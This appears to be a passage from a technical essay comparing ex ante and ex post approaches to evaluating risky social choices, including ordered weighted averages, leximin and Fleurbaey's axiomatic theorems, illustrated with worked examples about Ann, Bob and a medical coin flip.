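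For the coin flip and weights of 0.7 and 0.3, $r$ is 0.3 and $s$ is 0.5, so an ex post controller would give up almost 0.2 in expected utility for each person to avoid the coin flip. Even with weights of 0.51 and 0.49, it would give up almost 0.01.

The controller might instead flip the coin and then compensate the loser. If it could move utility between people without loss, it could give each person 0.5, and nobody would have reason to object. Adler and Sanchirico show that the ex ante and ex post approaches rank policies identically when a government can move utility freely both between people and between states. When transfers lose utility, the two approaches disagree about whether to make them. Suppose two people have utilities of 150 and 200 in one state and 250 and 100 in another, and the states are equally likely. In each state the government could take 25 from whoever is better off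 and give 24 to the other person. An ex post planner may think this worthwhile, but an ex ante planner sees only a loss of half a unit in each person's expected utility.

The ex ante rule can also violate dominance when people disagree about the option it recommends. Mongin and Pivato repeat an example from Adler and Sanchirico with two options. In the first, Ann gets 3 and Bob gets 1 for certain. In the second, a coin toss decides which of them gets 4 while the other gets nothing. With the same 0.7 and 0.3 weights, the certain option is worth 1.6 and each result of the toss only 1.2, but the ex ante rule chooses the toss because each person's expected amount is 2, which makes the toss worth 2. Unanimous preference can't justify this choice, since Ann expects more from the certain option and only Bob expects more from the toss.

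### What everyone would choose for themselves

When everyone does want the gamble, the ex ante side has a simple argument, which Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012) set out and then reject in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*. In their example, two ten-year-old boys, Adam and Bill, will soon go blind unless a stranger, Teresa, treats them. She has two medicines and must give both boys the same one. The first leaves each boy with a considerable visual impairment (utility 0.8). The second gives one boy excellent sight (utility 1) and leaves the other with a severe impairment (utility 0.65), and each boy is equally likely to get the better result.

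Each boy's expected utility is 0.825 with the second medicine. If Teresa chooses it, she can tell each boy that she weighed his possible gain against his possible loss exactly as a guardian with her information would have, and that she chose it for his sake. If she chooses the first medicine, she has to tell each boy that she gave him a worse prospect to prevent an inequality between him and someone else.

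Public bodies reason this way too. In 2009 the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended against routine mammograms for women aged 40 to 49 because it judged that the expected harms for each woman slightly outweighed the expected benefits. It did so even though screening would have greatly helped the women with undiagnosed cancer, who would otherwise be among the worst off.

Adler and Sanchirico favour the ex post approach, but they offer a more theoretical argument for the ex ante one. Suppose a fair policy is one that the people affected would agree to, and that each of them cares only about their own well-being. They would then agree to any change that raised everyone's expected utility. If a change improved some people's prospects and worsened others', a welfare function applied to expected utilities could determine whether to make it. Society's ranking would then reflect the terms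 of an agreement, which would explain why the ex ante approach requires individuals, but not society, to follow expected utility theory.

Adler and Sanchirico reply that the best-known contract theorists do not support these assumptions. John Rawls was concerned with the distribution of goods such as income, not of well-being, and Tim Scanlon allows that people who make an agreement may care about more than their own interests. This reply doesn't show that the argument is wrong. A more serious question is why the agreement that counts should be the one people would make before they know who wins, since the loser would prefer the safe split once the coin has landed.

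### Climate change that is bad in every scenario

Fleurbaey gives an example in which the ex ante approach seems to ignore a harm that is sure to occur. Suppose climate change will either benefit people near the poles and harm people near the equator, or do the reverse. In both cases, the distribution of well-being is much worse than it would be without climate change. But each person has a chance of gaining, so nobody's expected utility needs to fall. An ex ante egalitarian then considers climate change harmless, despite knowing that it will be a catastrophe.

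A smaller version replaces a guaranteed utility of 2 for each of two people with an even chance of (4, 0) or (0, 4). Each person still expects 2, so the ex ante value does not change. With the weights of 0.7 on the worse-off person and 0.3 on the better-off, the ex post value of either unequal outcome is only 1.2.

An ex ante egalitarian can borrow Broome's idea that a fair chance is part of the outcome. The utilities in each state then leave out that fairness, so dominance does not apply to them. Fleurbaey accepts this. He assumes that the utilities already include everything relevant about an outcome, including how it came about, and says that Diamond's criticism fails under that assumption.

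The answer is weaker for climate change than for a coin toss, because equal expectations do not guarantee fair treatment. Adler and Sanchirico adapt an example from Broome in which an official has one item to give to either of two people. The official could give it to the shorter person, or research both family trees and give it to whoever has less Jewish ancestry. If nobody yet knows what the research would find, the second policy gives both people the same expected utility and the first does not, yet the second is clearly no fairer. Climate change is similar in that people are uncertain which hemisphere or latitude will suffer, but nobody has held a lottery to decide it.

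### Deciding as a fully informed chooser would

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve explain why Teresa should care about dominance. In their first case, she knows that the second medicine would give Adam excellent sight and leave Bill severely impaired. She judges that outcome worse than a considerable impairment for both boys. Bill's guardian does not know which boy would benefit, so he still favours the second medicine. Teresa cannot justify it to Bill by saying that his guardian approved, because she knows the guardian approved out of ignorance.

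Next, suppose that Teresa doesn't know who would benefit but could easily find out. She should do so, and if she doesn't, the guardian's approval again doesn't excuse her. In the original case she has no way to find out. But she knows that whether the lucky one turned out to be Adam or Bill, she would choose the first medicine for the other's sake, so she should choose it now.

The general principle is that if someone knows they would rightly rank two options the same way in every possible state, they should already rank them that way. This supports the safe split over the coin flip, since an impartial controller who learned how the coin will land would find out only who wins. The principle doesn't settle whether the safe split is better than shared fate, because a fully informed controller would choose shared fate on heads, when both people get 1, and the safe split on tails. In that choice,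 the controller can still follow Ann's and Bob's expected utilities.

One reply from ex ante egalitarians is that before the controller tosses the coin, there may be no fact about how it will land, so Ann and Bob are not ignorant of anything. Fleurbaey concedes that this would matter in an indeterministic world, but points out that most practical risks involve facts that people don't know. For example, a patient's infection already belongs to one strain or another before anyone tests it.

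Another reply is that halving the dose could violate autonomy. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve make Adam and Bill children partly to set aside the idea that a stranger should respect people's own decisions about risk. But Ann and Bob may be adults who understand the odds and both ask the controller to draw lots. Halving the dose would then override an explicit request from everyone it affects, which is much harder to defend than overriding a guardian's guess.

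Mongin and Pivato report a further objection, by Matthias Hild, Richard Jeffrey and Mathias Risse, that an outcome under one description is a gamble under a more detailed one. Suppose half a dose is worth 0.35 to each patient. If that is a certain outcome, the ex post OWA is 0.35, so halving the dose is better than drawing lots, which scores 0.3. But under a more detailed description, half a dose might give each patient an independent 35 per cent chance of a full cure and otherwise do nothing. Both then recover with a probability of about 0.12, and exactly one recovers with a probability of about 0.46. The ex post value falls to 0.26, so drawing lots is better. The ex ante value is 0.35 under both descriptions. Unlike an ex ante controller, an ex post controller therefore needs a reason to stop adding detail at a particular point.

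The ex ante approach also has a problem with descriptions. *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* argues that the ex ante Pareto principle is not completely defined, because what it implies can depend on how people are identified. Ann and Bob each expect 0.5 from the coin flip, but "whoever loses the toss" expects 0. The paper favours a strict reading, on which an option must be better for everyone under every way of identifying them. If "whoever loses the toss" is an acceptable description, the coin flip fails this test, and ex ante Pareto no longer gives a reason to prefer it to the safe split.

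### Fleurbaey's theorem

An ex post controller has to give up ex ante Pareto in general, but it can keep it in some cases. Fleurbaey works out which rules do this. His solution uses the equally distributed equivalent of an outcome, which is the level of utility everyone would need to have for an equal outcome to be just as good. If the worse-off person's utility has a weight of 0.7 and the better-off person's has a weight of 0.3, the equally distributed equivalent of (1, 0) is 0.3.

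He assumes that society has a complete and consistent ranking of the options, and adds three axioms:

- If one option's result is at least as good as another's in every state, the option is at least as good. This is a form of statewise dominance.
- If two options never create any inequality, the one that gives everyone a higher expected utility is better.
- If two options involve no uncertainty, the one that gives everyone a higher utility is better.

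Together with continuity, these axioms imply that society must rank options by their expected equally distributed equivalent:

$$V = \sum_s p(s)\,e\big(u_1(s), \dots, u_n(s)\big)$$

The proof replaces the outcome in each state with its equally distributed equivalent. Under the coin flip, this turns (1, 0) on heads and (0, 1) on tails into (0.3, 0.3) on both. By dominance, the new option and the old one are equally good. The new option contains no inequality, so everyone faces the same gamble, and the second axiom requires ranking such gambles by expected utility. Each person's expected utility under it is the expected value of $e$. The expectation in the formula comes from how each individual evaluates risk; Fleurbaey never assumes that society obeys expected utility theory.

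The theorem rules out a popular way of favouring the worse-off ex post, which is to add up a concave function of people's utilities and take the expectation. A concave function rises more slowly as utility grows, so a gain counts for more when it goes to someone who has less. With the square root, for example, the safe split scores $2\sqrt{0.4}$, or about 1.26, while shared fate scores 2 on heads and 0 on tails, which averages to 1. The rule ranks the safe split higher, even though shared fate gives Ann and Bob each a higher expected utility and neither option can make them unequal. The rule is meant to limit inequality, but it also makes the controller more cautious on Ann's and Bob's behalf than they are themselves.

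To correct this, the controller can average the square roots across people, square the result, and then take the expectation across states. This leaves the ranking of riskless outcomes unchanged but makes each score an equally distributed equivalent.

| Option | Expected sum of square roots | Corrected rule | Expected OWA | Expected minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure gift | 1 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0 |
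| Coin flip | 1 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Shared fate | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Safe split | 1.26 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

An expected OWA needs no correction. Its weights sum to one, so if everyone has the same utility $x$, the OWA is also $x$:

$$w_1x + w_2x + \dots + w_nx = x$$

The OWA of any outcome is therefore that outcome's equally distributed equivalent, and the same is true of its minimum. Both rules rank shared fate above the safe split, as Ann and Bob would, and depart from ex ante Pareto only when inequality is possible.

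Some people doubt the second axiom because when everyone takes the same risk, bad luck is a catastrophe for the whole population. Fleurbaey suggests that this worry is really about later generations, who might never exist, and his population already includes them. His approach instead ranks a hazard that is certain to kill exactly one of two people as worst, one that kills each independently with a probability of one half as next worst, and one that is equally likely to kill both or neither as least bad. The expected number of deaths is one in every case, and the expected sum of a concave function is also the same for all three hazards.

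### People whom the choice does not affect

The corrected rules generally give up a principle that the expected sum satisfies. The principle is that if someone faces the same risk under both options, that person's utility should make no difference to which option is better. Adler, Bossert and colleagues (2025), in *Ex post approaches to prioritarianism and sufficientarianism*, include it among the axioms from which they derive the expected sum. They acknowledge that the expected sum violates ex ante Pareto. Fleurbaey's rules satisfy more of ex ante Pareto, but in general they violate the principle about unaffected people.

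Under an expected OWA, whether one person may take a gamble can depend on how well off someone else is, even if the gamble doesn't affect that other person. Suppose Ann can have 2 for certain or an even chance of 4.1 or 0.1, which gives her an expected 2.1. Bob has 2 whatever she does. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the gamble has a value of 1.65 and the certain option 2, so the controller refuses the gamble. If Bob had 5 instead, the gamble would have a value of 2.97 and the certain option 2.9, so the controller would allow it.

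Fleurbaey proves that this problem affects every rule that satisfies dominance and favours equality. Suppose the controller did allow the gamble when Bob has 2, because only Ann is affected and she expects to gain. It must also prefer 2 for each person to an equal gamble that gives both 2.9 on heads or 0.9 on tails, because the expected value of that gamble is only 1.9. Ann's gamble should therefore be better than the equal gamble. But on heads, the equal gamble produces (2.9, 2.9), with an OWA score of 2.9, while Ann's produces (4.1, 2), with a score of 2.63. On tails, the equal gamble produces (0.9, 0.9), with a score of 0.9, while Ann's produces (0.1, 2), with a score of 0.67. The equal gamble scores higher both times, so dominance requires the opposite ranking. Only a weighted sum of utilities always avoids this contradiction.

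The dead are the largest group of people who face no risk, and Fleurbaey's rules imply that the well-being of past generations can affect which risks living people should take. He replies that the rules he favours restrict only risks that could leave people worse off than their ancestors, which resembles the idea of sustainability. This defence is reasonable for generations but works less well in a clinic, where whether Ann may try a risky drug should not depend on how ill an unrelated patient is. An ex post controller would have to decide who counts as a beneficiary before ruling on her case, while an ex ante OWA always approves a change that raises one person's expected utility and leaves everyone else's unchanged.

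### When people have different attitudes to risk

Fleurbaey's theorem uses the same utilities to compare people and to describe how each person weighs risks. *A new puzzle in the social evaluation of risk* (Fleurbaey and Zuber, 2020) shows that a controller that respects dominance cannot easily separate these two uses.

Suppose the controller thinks that attitudes to risk are irrelevant once nothing is uncertain, so it regards Ann and Bob as equally well off whenever they have the same amount of money. Ann's utility is the square root of her money in dollars, and Bob's is simply the amount, so Ann is more cautious. She is indifferent between \$25 for certain and an even chance of \$100 or nothing, while Bob prefers the gamble. Whether the gamble pays \$100 or nothing, it leaves Ann and Bob equally well off, so by dominance it is equally good for both of them. The certain \$25 is also equally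 good for both. Since the two options are equally good for Ann, they must be equally good for Bob as well, which contradicts his preference for the gamble.

The controller must therefore give up one of three things: dominance, respect for people's own attitudes to risk, or the idea that those attitudes don't affect how well off someone is when nothing is uncertain. The conflict arises even without any concern for equality.

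An ex ante controller would most naturally give up dominance. It can value each person's gamble at the certain amount that the person considers equally good, which is \$25 for Ann and \$50 for Bob. But then it may judge Ann worse off than Bob even if she will have more money in every state. For example, a gamble that paid \$110 or \$1 would be worth about \$33 to her, still less than Bob's \$50. An ex post controller that wants to keep dominance and respect Bob's choice has to accept that two people with the same money can differ in well-being because one is more cautious. The utilities in the example of the coin flip and the safe split already assume this.

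### Whose probabilities should the controller use?

So far, everyone has agreed on the odds. The case for ex ante Pareto is much weaker when people disagree about them. Suppose Ann is 70 per cent sure that the coin will land heads and Bob is 70 per cent sure that it will land tails. Each expects 0.7 from the coin flip, so both would turn down a safe split worth 0.6 each, but only because at least one of them is wrong about the odds. The split would give them a total of 1.2, while the coin flip gives them a total of 1 whichever way it lands.

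In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) calls this spurious unanimity because people share a preference but not the reasons for it. He argues that a preference alone does not give a public decision-maker a reason to act. The reasons behind it might, but here Ann's and Bob's contradict each other. His argument doesn't assume either of them is irrational, since reasonable people can start from different probabilities.

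Utilitarians can ignore this dispute when everyone shares the same probabilities, but not when people disagree about them in this way. If Ann and Bob each use their own probabilities, their expected utilities from the coin flip sum to 1.4, although their actual utilities sum to 1 however the coin lands. Harsanyi's premises conflict in such cases, and Mongin and Pivato explain that the conflict generally remains even if society only has to obey statewise dominance instead of expected utility theory.

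Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed that society should respect unanimous preferences only when they concern events to which everyone assigns the same probability. Under standard assumptions about rational choice, society's probabilities must then be a weighted average of individuals' probabilities. Mongin and Pivato show how this can go wrong when people have different evidence. In a medical version of their example, Ann and Bob have the same infection, and everyone initially gives strains A, B and C probabilities of 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49. Ann sees a test result that rules out C, and Bob sees one that rules out A. This leaves Ann 96 per cent sure of A and Bob 96 per cent sure of C. Both therefore think a drug that works against A and C but not B is 96 per cent likely to work, so even the restricted principle endorses it. An equal average of their probabilities gives strain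 B only 4 per cent. But the two results together prove that the strain is B, so the drug will fail.

A controller should therefore ask people for their evidence as well as their conclusions. *Fair management of social risk* (Fleurbaey and Zuber, 2016) tentatively suggests that society should combine people's beliefs first, separately from their preferences. Otherwise, society's views about inequality could influence how it deals with unknown probabilities. Fleurbaey's theorem already assumes a single set of probabilities, the evaluator's best estimate, which may draw on what other people believe.

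An ex ante controller can also rely on its own best estimate, as a comment on the LessWrong post proposed, but it can then no longer claim to do what everyone would choose, only what they would choose if they had its information. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve would ask why the controller should correct people's beliefs up to that point but ignore what it knows they would learn later. The ex ante side's best answer is that the controller can share only evidence that exists, and before a fair toss there is no evidence about who will win.

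## How do ordered weighted averages and leximin rank gambles at each stage?

The ex ante and ex post values of an ordered weighted average (OWA) differ only when people might change ranks. If Ann is better off than Bob in every state, her utility always has the same weight, so the controller gets the same value whether it applies the weights before or after averaging over states. Leximin depends on ranks too, but it produces no number to average, so its ex post version is harder to define.

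### The gap between the two OWA values

Let $u_{(k)}(s)$ be the utility of whoever is $k$-th from the bottom in state $s$. Each rank has the same weight in every state, so the ex post value of an OWA is a weighted sum of averages:

$$V_{\text{ex post}} = \sum_s p(s)\sum_k w_k\,u_{(k)}(s) = \sum_k w_k\,E[u_{(k)}]$$

The expected order statistics $E[u_{(k)}]$ are 0 and 1 for the coin flip, and 0.5 and 0.5 for shared fate. The ex ante rule applies the same weights to Ann's and Bob's expected utilities, which are both 0.5 under either option.

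The ex post value never exceeds the ex ante value. In every state, an OWA pairs the largest weight with the lowest utility, the next largest weight with the next lowest utility, and so on, and no other pairing gives a lower total. If the controller instead fixed each person's weight in advance by the rank of their expected utility, the total in each state would be at least as high as the OWA. The expected value of these totals is the ex ante value.

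This is a case of Jensen's inequality, which holds that a concave function of an average is at least as large as the average of the function. Lumet and colleagues prove it for every OWA whose weights never rise with rank, and their proof also gives the size of the gap. Number the people from lowest expected utility to highest, and let $r_s(i)$ be person $i$'s rank in state $s$. Then:

$$V_{\text{ex ante}} - V_{\text{ex post}} = \sum_s p(s)\sum_i \big(w_i - w_{r_s(i)}\big)\,u_i(s)$$

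For two people, this simplifies to a formula about the difference between their utilities, $d = u_{\text{Ann}} - u_{\text{Bob}}$:

$$V_{\text{ex ante}} - V_{\text{ex post}} = \frac{w_1 - w_2}{2}\,\Big(E|d| - \big|E[d]\big|\Big)$$

Here $E|d|$ is the average inequality between Ann and Bob after the uncertainty resolves, and $|E[d]|$ is the inequality between their expected utilities. For the coin flip these are 1 and 0, so the gap is half the difference between the weights. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the gap is 0.2, which is the ex ante value of 0.5 minus the ex post value of 0.3. Both inequalities are 1 for the sure gift and 0 for shared fate, so neither option has a gap.

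The gap between the ex ante and ex post values can grow while people's prospects become more equal. In an example from Adler and Sanchirico, two people have utilities of (40, 60) in one state and (80, 20) in another, and the states are equally likely. A policy transfers 20 from the worse-off person to the better-off one in the first state and 10 in the second, so the utilities become (20, 80) and (90, 10). Inequality rises in both states, but the expected utilities move from (60, 40) to (55, 45). With weights of 0.7 on the worse-off person and 0.3 on the better-off one, the ex ante value rises from 46 to 48 while the ex post value falls from 42 to 36.

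If an OWA's weights are proportional to $n, n-1, \dots, 1$, then in a large population the OWA is approximately the average utility multiplied by $1 - G$. The Gini coefficient $G$ is half the average difference between two people's utilities, divided by the average utility. Inequality in expected utilities therefore lowers the ex ante value, and inequality in realised utilities lowers the ex post value.

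Whether the ex ante or the ex post value is higher depends on both the welfare ranking and the numbers that represent it. Lumet and colleagues illustrate this with the product of people's utilities. If two people both have 1 or both have 3, at even odds, the expected product (the ex post value) is 5, but the product of their expected utilities (the ex ante value) is 4. The sum of the logarithms of utilities ranks riskless outcomes in the same order as the product, but it makes the ex post value the lower one. An OWA avoids this ambiguity because its value is on the same scale as the utilities.

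### When nobody can change places

If the weights fall strictly with rank, the gap is zero exactly when the same ranking of people, allowing ties, holds in every state. If two people are out of order in some state, the fixed weights and the OWA weights give different totals in that state, and the gap is positive. Adler and Sanchirico call the possibility of such a change in ranking "rank uncertainty".

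In one example, three people have utilities of (50, 20, 51) in one state, (41, 40, 60) in another and (85, 60, 100) in a third. The second person is always worst off and the third always best off. If the states are equally likely and the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the OWA is about 51.67 both ex ante and ex post. Swapping the 50 and the 51 in the first state puts the first person ahead of the third in that state and creates a gap of about 0.03 between the two stages. The gap is small because the two people who change places have nearly the same utility and the weights on their ranks differ by only 0.1.

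When two ranks have the same weight, people can swap them from one state to another without creating a gap between the ex ante and ex post values. For example, if all the weight is on the worst-off person, the two values are equal whenever the same person is worst off in every state, however the others are ranked.

A controller that uses an OWA therefore doesn't have to choose between ex ante and ex post for every uncertain decision. If one patient is in intensive care and the other has a sprained ankle, and no available treatment could change which of them is worse off, both rules choose the same treatment. A controller that adds up the square roots of utilities can't rely on certain ranks to make the two rules agree. Adler and Sanchirico show that the ex ante value it assigns exceeds the ex post value for every policy with uncertain utilities, even if everyone's rank is certain.

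### Leximin has no welfare number

Endriss cites a proof by the economist Hervé Moulin that no function can represent the leximin ranking by giving each outcome a single number. The usual argument compares $(x, x+1)$ with $(x, x+2)$ for every real number $x$. Leximin ranks $(x, x+2)$ higher, so the function would have to leave an interval between the two scores. If $y$ is larger than $x$, leximin ranks both outcomes for $y$ above both outcomes for $x$, so the intervals for different values of $x$ cannot overlap. Each interval contains a fraction, so each value of $x$ would need a different fraction, which is impossible because there are more real numbers than fractions.

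The problem disappears if the controller has only finitely many options. Adler and Sanchirico point out that an OWA with enough weight on the worst-off can then reproduce the leximin ranking exactly. But the controller needs more than a ranking to evaluate gambles. Suppose it gives a score of 0 to (0, 0), 1 to (0.4, 0.4) and 2 to (1, 1). Shared fate then has an expected score of 1, the same as the safe split. If it gives (1, 1) a score of 10 instead, the leximin ranking is unchanged, but shared fate has an expected score of 5. "Expected leximin welfare" is therefore undefined until someone decides how to weigh chances of different outcomes against each other.

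### Three ways to apply leximin to outcomes

Fleurbaey applies leximin to the list of expected order statistics:

$$\big(E[u_{(1)}],\,E[u_{(2)}],\,\dots,\,E[u_{(n)}]\big)$$

A more cautious method is to compare outcomes state by state. One option is at least as good as another only if leximin ranks its outcome at least as high in every state. This avoids deciding how to weigh chances, but it leaves many pairs of options unranked. Shared fate is better than the safe split on heads and worse on tails, so the method ranks neither above the other. It also could not rank an option above the safe split if that option gave both people 1 except in one case in a million. Computer scientists often use "ex post" in a similarly strict sense. Barak and Talgam-Cohen contrast their own measure, an expected value, with fairness conditions in voting and fair division that must hold however the uncertainty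 resolves.

The controller could also pool every person's utility in every state into one list and apply leximin to that. A related rule in *Assessing risky social decisions* (Fleurbaey 2006) ranks gambles only by the lowest utility that anyone has in any state. Pooling can rank any two options, but it ignores probabilities. The controller would choose a guaranteed utility of 0.01 for both Ann and Bob over a gamble that gives them both 1 with a probability of 99.9 per cent and 0 otherwise, which is far more cautious than either would want.

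| Options | Expected order statistics | State by state | Pooled utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip or safe split | Safe split | Safe split | Safe split |
| Shared fate or safe split | Shared fate | No ranking | Safe split |
| Shared fate or coin flip | Shared fate | No ranking | Equally good |

How pooling ranks gambles also depends on how finely the controller divides up the states. The mirror image of shared fate gives both people 1 on tails and 0 on heads. Each gamble puts two ones and two zeros on the list, so pooling ranks them equally. If the controller splits heads into "heads and it rains" and "heads and it stays dry", shared fate has four ones and two zeros, while its mirror image has two ones and four zeros. Pooling now ranks shared fate higher, even though the rain affects nobody.

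Expected order statistics have neither problem, and they also connect leximin to the OWA. Suppose each weight is a fraction $\alpha$ of the one before, and two options first differ in the expected utility of the $k$-th person from the bottom, by an amount $\delta$. If no later difference is larger than $M$, the better option under leximin also has the higher ex post OWA whenever:

$$\alpha < \frac{\delta}{\delta + M}$$

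As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the ex post OWA eventually ranks any two options the same way as ex post leximin, unless leximin ranks them equal. But no single value of $\alpha$ works for every pair, because $\delta$ can be arbitrarily small.

### Independence without continuity

Ex post leximin satisfies independence. Expected order statistics are linear in probabilities, so if the controller mixes two options with a third at the same odds, every difference between the two options' expected order statistics shrinks by the same proportion. The first difference therefore stays in the same position and favours the same option. Ex ante leximin, like an ex ante OWA, violates independence because it ranks the coin flip above the sure gift.

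Ex post leximin violates continuity. Suppose Ann has 0.4 whatever happens, and the controller can give Bob either 0.4 or 1, so it gives him 1. Now suppose that giving Bob 1 has a one-in-a-billion chance of leaving both people with nothing. The expected utility of whoever is worse off falls slightly below 0.4, so the controller gives Bob 0.4 instead. Continuity requires that a small enough risk not reverse the choice, but under leximin any such risk reverses it, however small. Ex ante leximin makes the same choice, since Ann's own expected utility also falls below 0.4.

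*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025), a paper on sequential decisions with lexicographic preferences, describes a 1954 theorem by Hausner that covers rankings of this kind. Under the theorem, a complete and consistent ranking of lotteries satisfies independence exactly when a list of utilities can represent it, with their expected values compared lexicographically. If the ranking also satisfies continuity, a single utility is enough. For ex post leximin, the list is the people's utilities, sorted from lowest to highest.

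Other lists would also rank certain outcomes by leximin and satisfy independence. If the controller took the square root of each utility before averaging, it would prefer the safe split to shared fate, as it does when it sums square roots.

### Fleurbaey's route to maximin and leximin

Fleurbaey rules out such lists by requiring society to follow people's expected utilities when everyone faces the same gamble. He combines this with an axiom he calls the Omniscience Principle, which is closely related to statewise dominance. If two outcomes would be equally good if they were certain, the controller can replace one with the other in any state without changing the gamble's value.

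Fleurbaey defends the axiom by imagining a device that selects a winner and has the winner's name written on it. An impartial evaluator does not care whether the name is Ann's or Bob's, so covering the name should not matter either. A coin is like a device with a covered name, because the way someone tosses it determines who wins. Diamond could reply that an evaluator can be indifferent between the names and still care how the winner was chosen. Fleurbaey partly concedes this. He considers the sure gift to Ann equivalent to the coin flip if an earlier toss selected her, but not if she won because she is the niece of the king's butler.

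Two further conditions are that an option is better if it gives everyone more in every state, and that the ranking is continuous. The last axiom, Hammond Equity, is much more demanding. It applies when one person is better off than another in every state. Lowering the better-off person's utility and raising the worse-off person's in every state then never makes things worse, however small the gain and however large the loss, as long as their order isn't reversed and no one else is affected.

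Only ex post maximin satisfies all these axioms. It ranks options by the expected utility of whoever turns out worst off. Comparing (0.3, 100) with (0.4, 0.4) shows why. Hammond Equity implies that (0.35, 0.36) is at least as good as (0.3, 100). Since (0.4, 0.4) gives both people more than (0.35, 0.36), it must be better than (0.3, 100), even though the second person loses 99.6 and the first gains only 0.1.

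Maximin is indifferent to improvements for anyone who is not worst off. To correct this, Fleurbaey requires that raising one person's utility in every state, without lowering anyone else's, always counts as an improvement. He drops continuity, which leximin violates, and requires the rule to treat people alike. He also extends the principle about shared gambles to cases where people are unequal, so that society must follow people's expected utilities whenever neither option involves rank uncertainty. Leximin on expected order statistics is the only rule that satisfies the new set of axioms.

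The proof relabels people in each state from worst off to best off, so that each label always marks the same rank. This leaves the gamble exactly as good as before, because the rule treats people alike and the Omniscience Principle lets the controller relabel one state at a time. The relabelled gamble has no rank uncertainty, so only the labels' expected utilities matter, and these are the expected order statistics. Hammond Equity and the requirement about improvements then imply that the controller must compare the expected order statistics by leximin.

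Without the extended principle, stranger rules would satisfy the axioms. In one of Fleurbaey's examples, the controller uses probabilities to evaluate the worst-off person, but considers only the smallest possible gap between that person and the next, however unlikely it is. Suppose Ann has 0.2 for certain, and Bob can have either 0.3 for certain or a gamble that gives him 1 unless a one-in-a-million accident leaves him with 0.2. The smallest gap in the gamble is zero, so the controller chooses the certain 0.3, even though Bob would much rather gamble and could never end up worse off than Ann.

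In his later paper, Fleurbaey shows that nearly the same axioms lead to an ex post OWA if continuity replaces Hammond Equity. The weights must be positive, and they fall with rank if the rule also favours equality. The choice between the two rules depends on whether a large enough gain to better-off people can outweigh a small loss to the worst-off. Adler and Sanchirico think it can, and they find leximin troubling because it would impose large losses on other poor people for a tiny gain to the poorest. Hammond Equity rules out that trade-off, so Fleurbaey's leximin theorem gives them little reason to change their minds.

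### The lowest payoff in every state

Miyagishima (2017), in *Efficiency, Equity, and Social Rationality under Uncertainty*, derives an equally extreme priority for the worst-off from an equity axiom that looks much weaker. It requires only that a transfer of money from a richer person to a poorer one be acceptable when both have the same attitude to risk, the richer person stays richer, and nothing is uncertain. His other axioms include statewise dominance and the condition that attitudes to risk should not affect the ranking of riskless outcomes. Another requires society to approve a gamble if everyone has the same preferences, everyone wants to take it, and it leaves people more equal in every state than before. Together, the axioms imply that a gain to a poorer person always outweighs a loss to a richer one, as long as their order stays the same.

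The resulting rule does not require that utilities be comparable between people, or even that people follow expected utility theory. The controller takes the lowest payoff that anyone receives in each state and treats these payoffs as a single gamble. It then finds the certain amount that each person would consider as good as that gamble, and values the option at the lowest of these amounts. Suppose Ann and Bob both receive \$100 on heads and nothing on tails. A cautious Ann might value the gamble at \$25 and a risk-neutral Bob at \$50, so the option would be worth \$25. If the coin instead decides which of them receives the \$100, the lowest payoff is zero in both states, so the option is worth \$0.

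Miyagishima proves only that an option with a strictly higher value is better, which leaves open how to rank options with equal values. Ranking options by this value alone would violate one of his axioms, so he has to weaken that axiom to obtain a complete rule.

The most cautious person's attitude to risk can also determine what everyone else gets. Suppose Ann has \$200 for certain, and the controller can give Bob either a certain \$30 or an even chance of \$100 or nothing. Bob has the lowest payoff whatever happens, and only he would bear the risk. He values the gamble at \$50 and wants to take it. But Ann would value it at only \$25, so the controller gives Bob the \$30.

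### A gamble that separates the two rules

Leximin on expected order statistics agrees with the OWA with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 about all of Ann's and Bob's original options, but the two rules disagree if the loser of the toss receives something. Suppose the clinic also has a painkiller that gives a patient relief worth 0.3 but doesn't combine with the medicine. The controller can toss a coin to decide who gets the full dose and give the painkiller to the other patient, which results in (1, 0.3) or (0.3, 1) at even odds. Or it can still halve the dose, which gives each patient 0.4.

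Both patients expect 0.65 from the toss, so the ex ante OWA and ex ante leximin both choose it. Ex post, the worse-off patient always has 0.3 and the better-off patient always has 1. Leximin refuses the toss because 0.3 is less than 0.4. The OWA chooses it if:

$$0.3\,w_1 + 1\,(1 - w_1) > 0.4, \qquad \text{so} \qquad w_1 < \tfrac{6}{7}$$

With a weight of 0.7 on the worse-off patient, the toss is worth 0.51 and the controller takes it, though it refused the original coin flip, in which the loser gets nothing. At a weight of 6/7, the worse-off patient counts six times as much as the better-off one, so a loss of 0.1 to the first cancels a gain of 0.6 to the second.

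If half a dose were worth exactly 0.3, the worse-off patient would do equally well either way, so leximin would decide by the better-off patient and choose the toss. At 0.3001, it would halve the dose. An OWA with a worst-off weight just above 6/7 also halves the dose when half is worth 0.4, but it would choose the toss if the full dose became somewhat more valuable.

### When people share the same fate

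Ex ante rules use only each person's expected utility, so they ignore any connection between people's fates. For an ex post OWA or ex post leximin, the connection can decide the matter. Suppose Ann and Bob each have an even chance of 1 or 0, and let $q$ be the probability that both get 1. The expected utility of the worse-off person is then $q$, that of the better-off person is $1-q$, and the ex post OWA is:

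$$V_{\text{ex post}} = w_2 + q\,(w_1 - w_2)$$

| Connection | Probability that both get 1 | Exactly one gets 1 | Both get 0 | Ex ante OWA | Ex post OWA | Expected utility of the worse-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite fates (coin flip) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Independent fates | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Shared fate | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the clinic has two batches of a drug, each with an independent 50% chance of working, an ex post controller would treat both patients from the same batch. An ex ante controller would have no reason to prefer this, and neither would Ann or Bob if each cares only about their own recovery.

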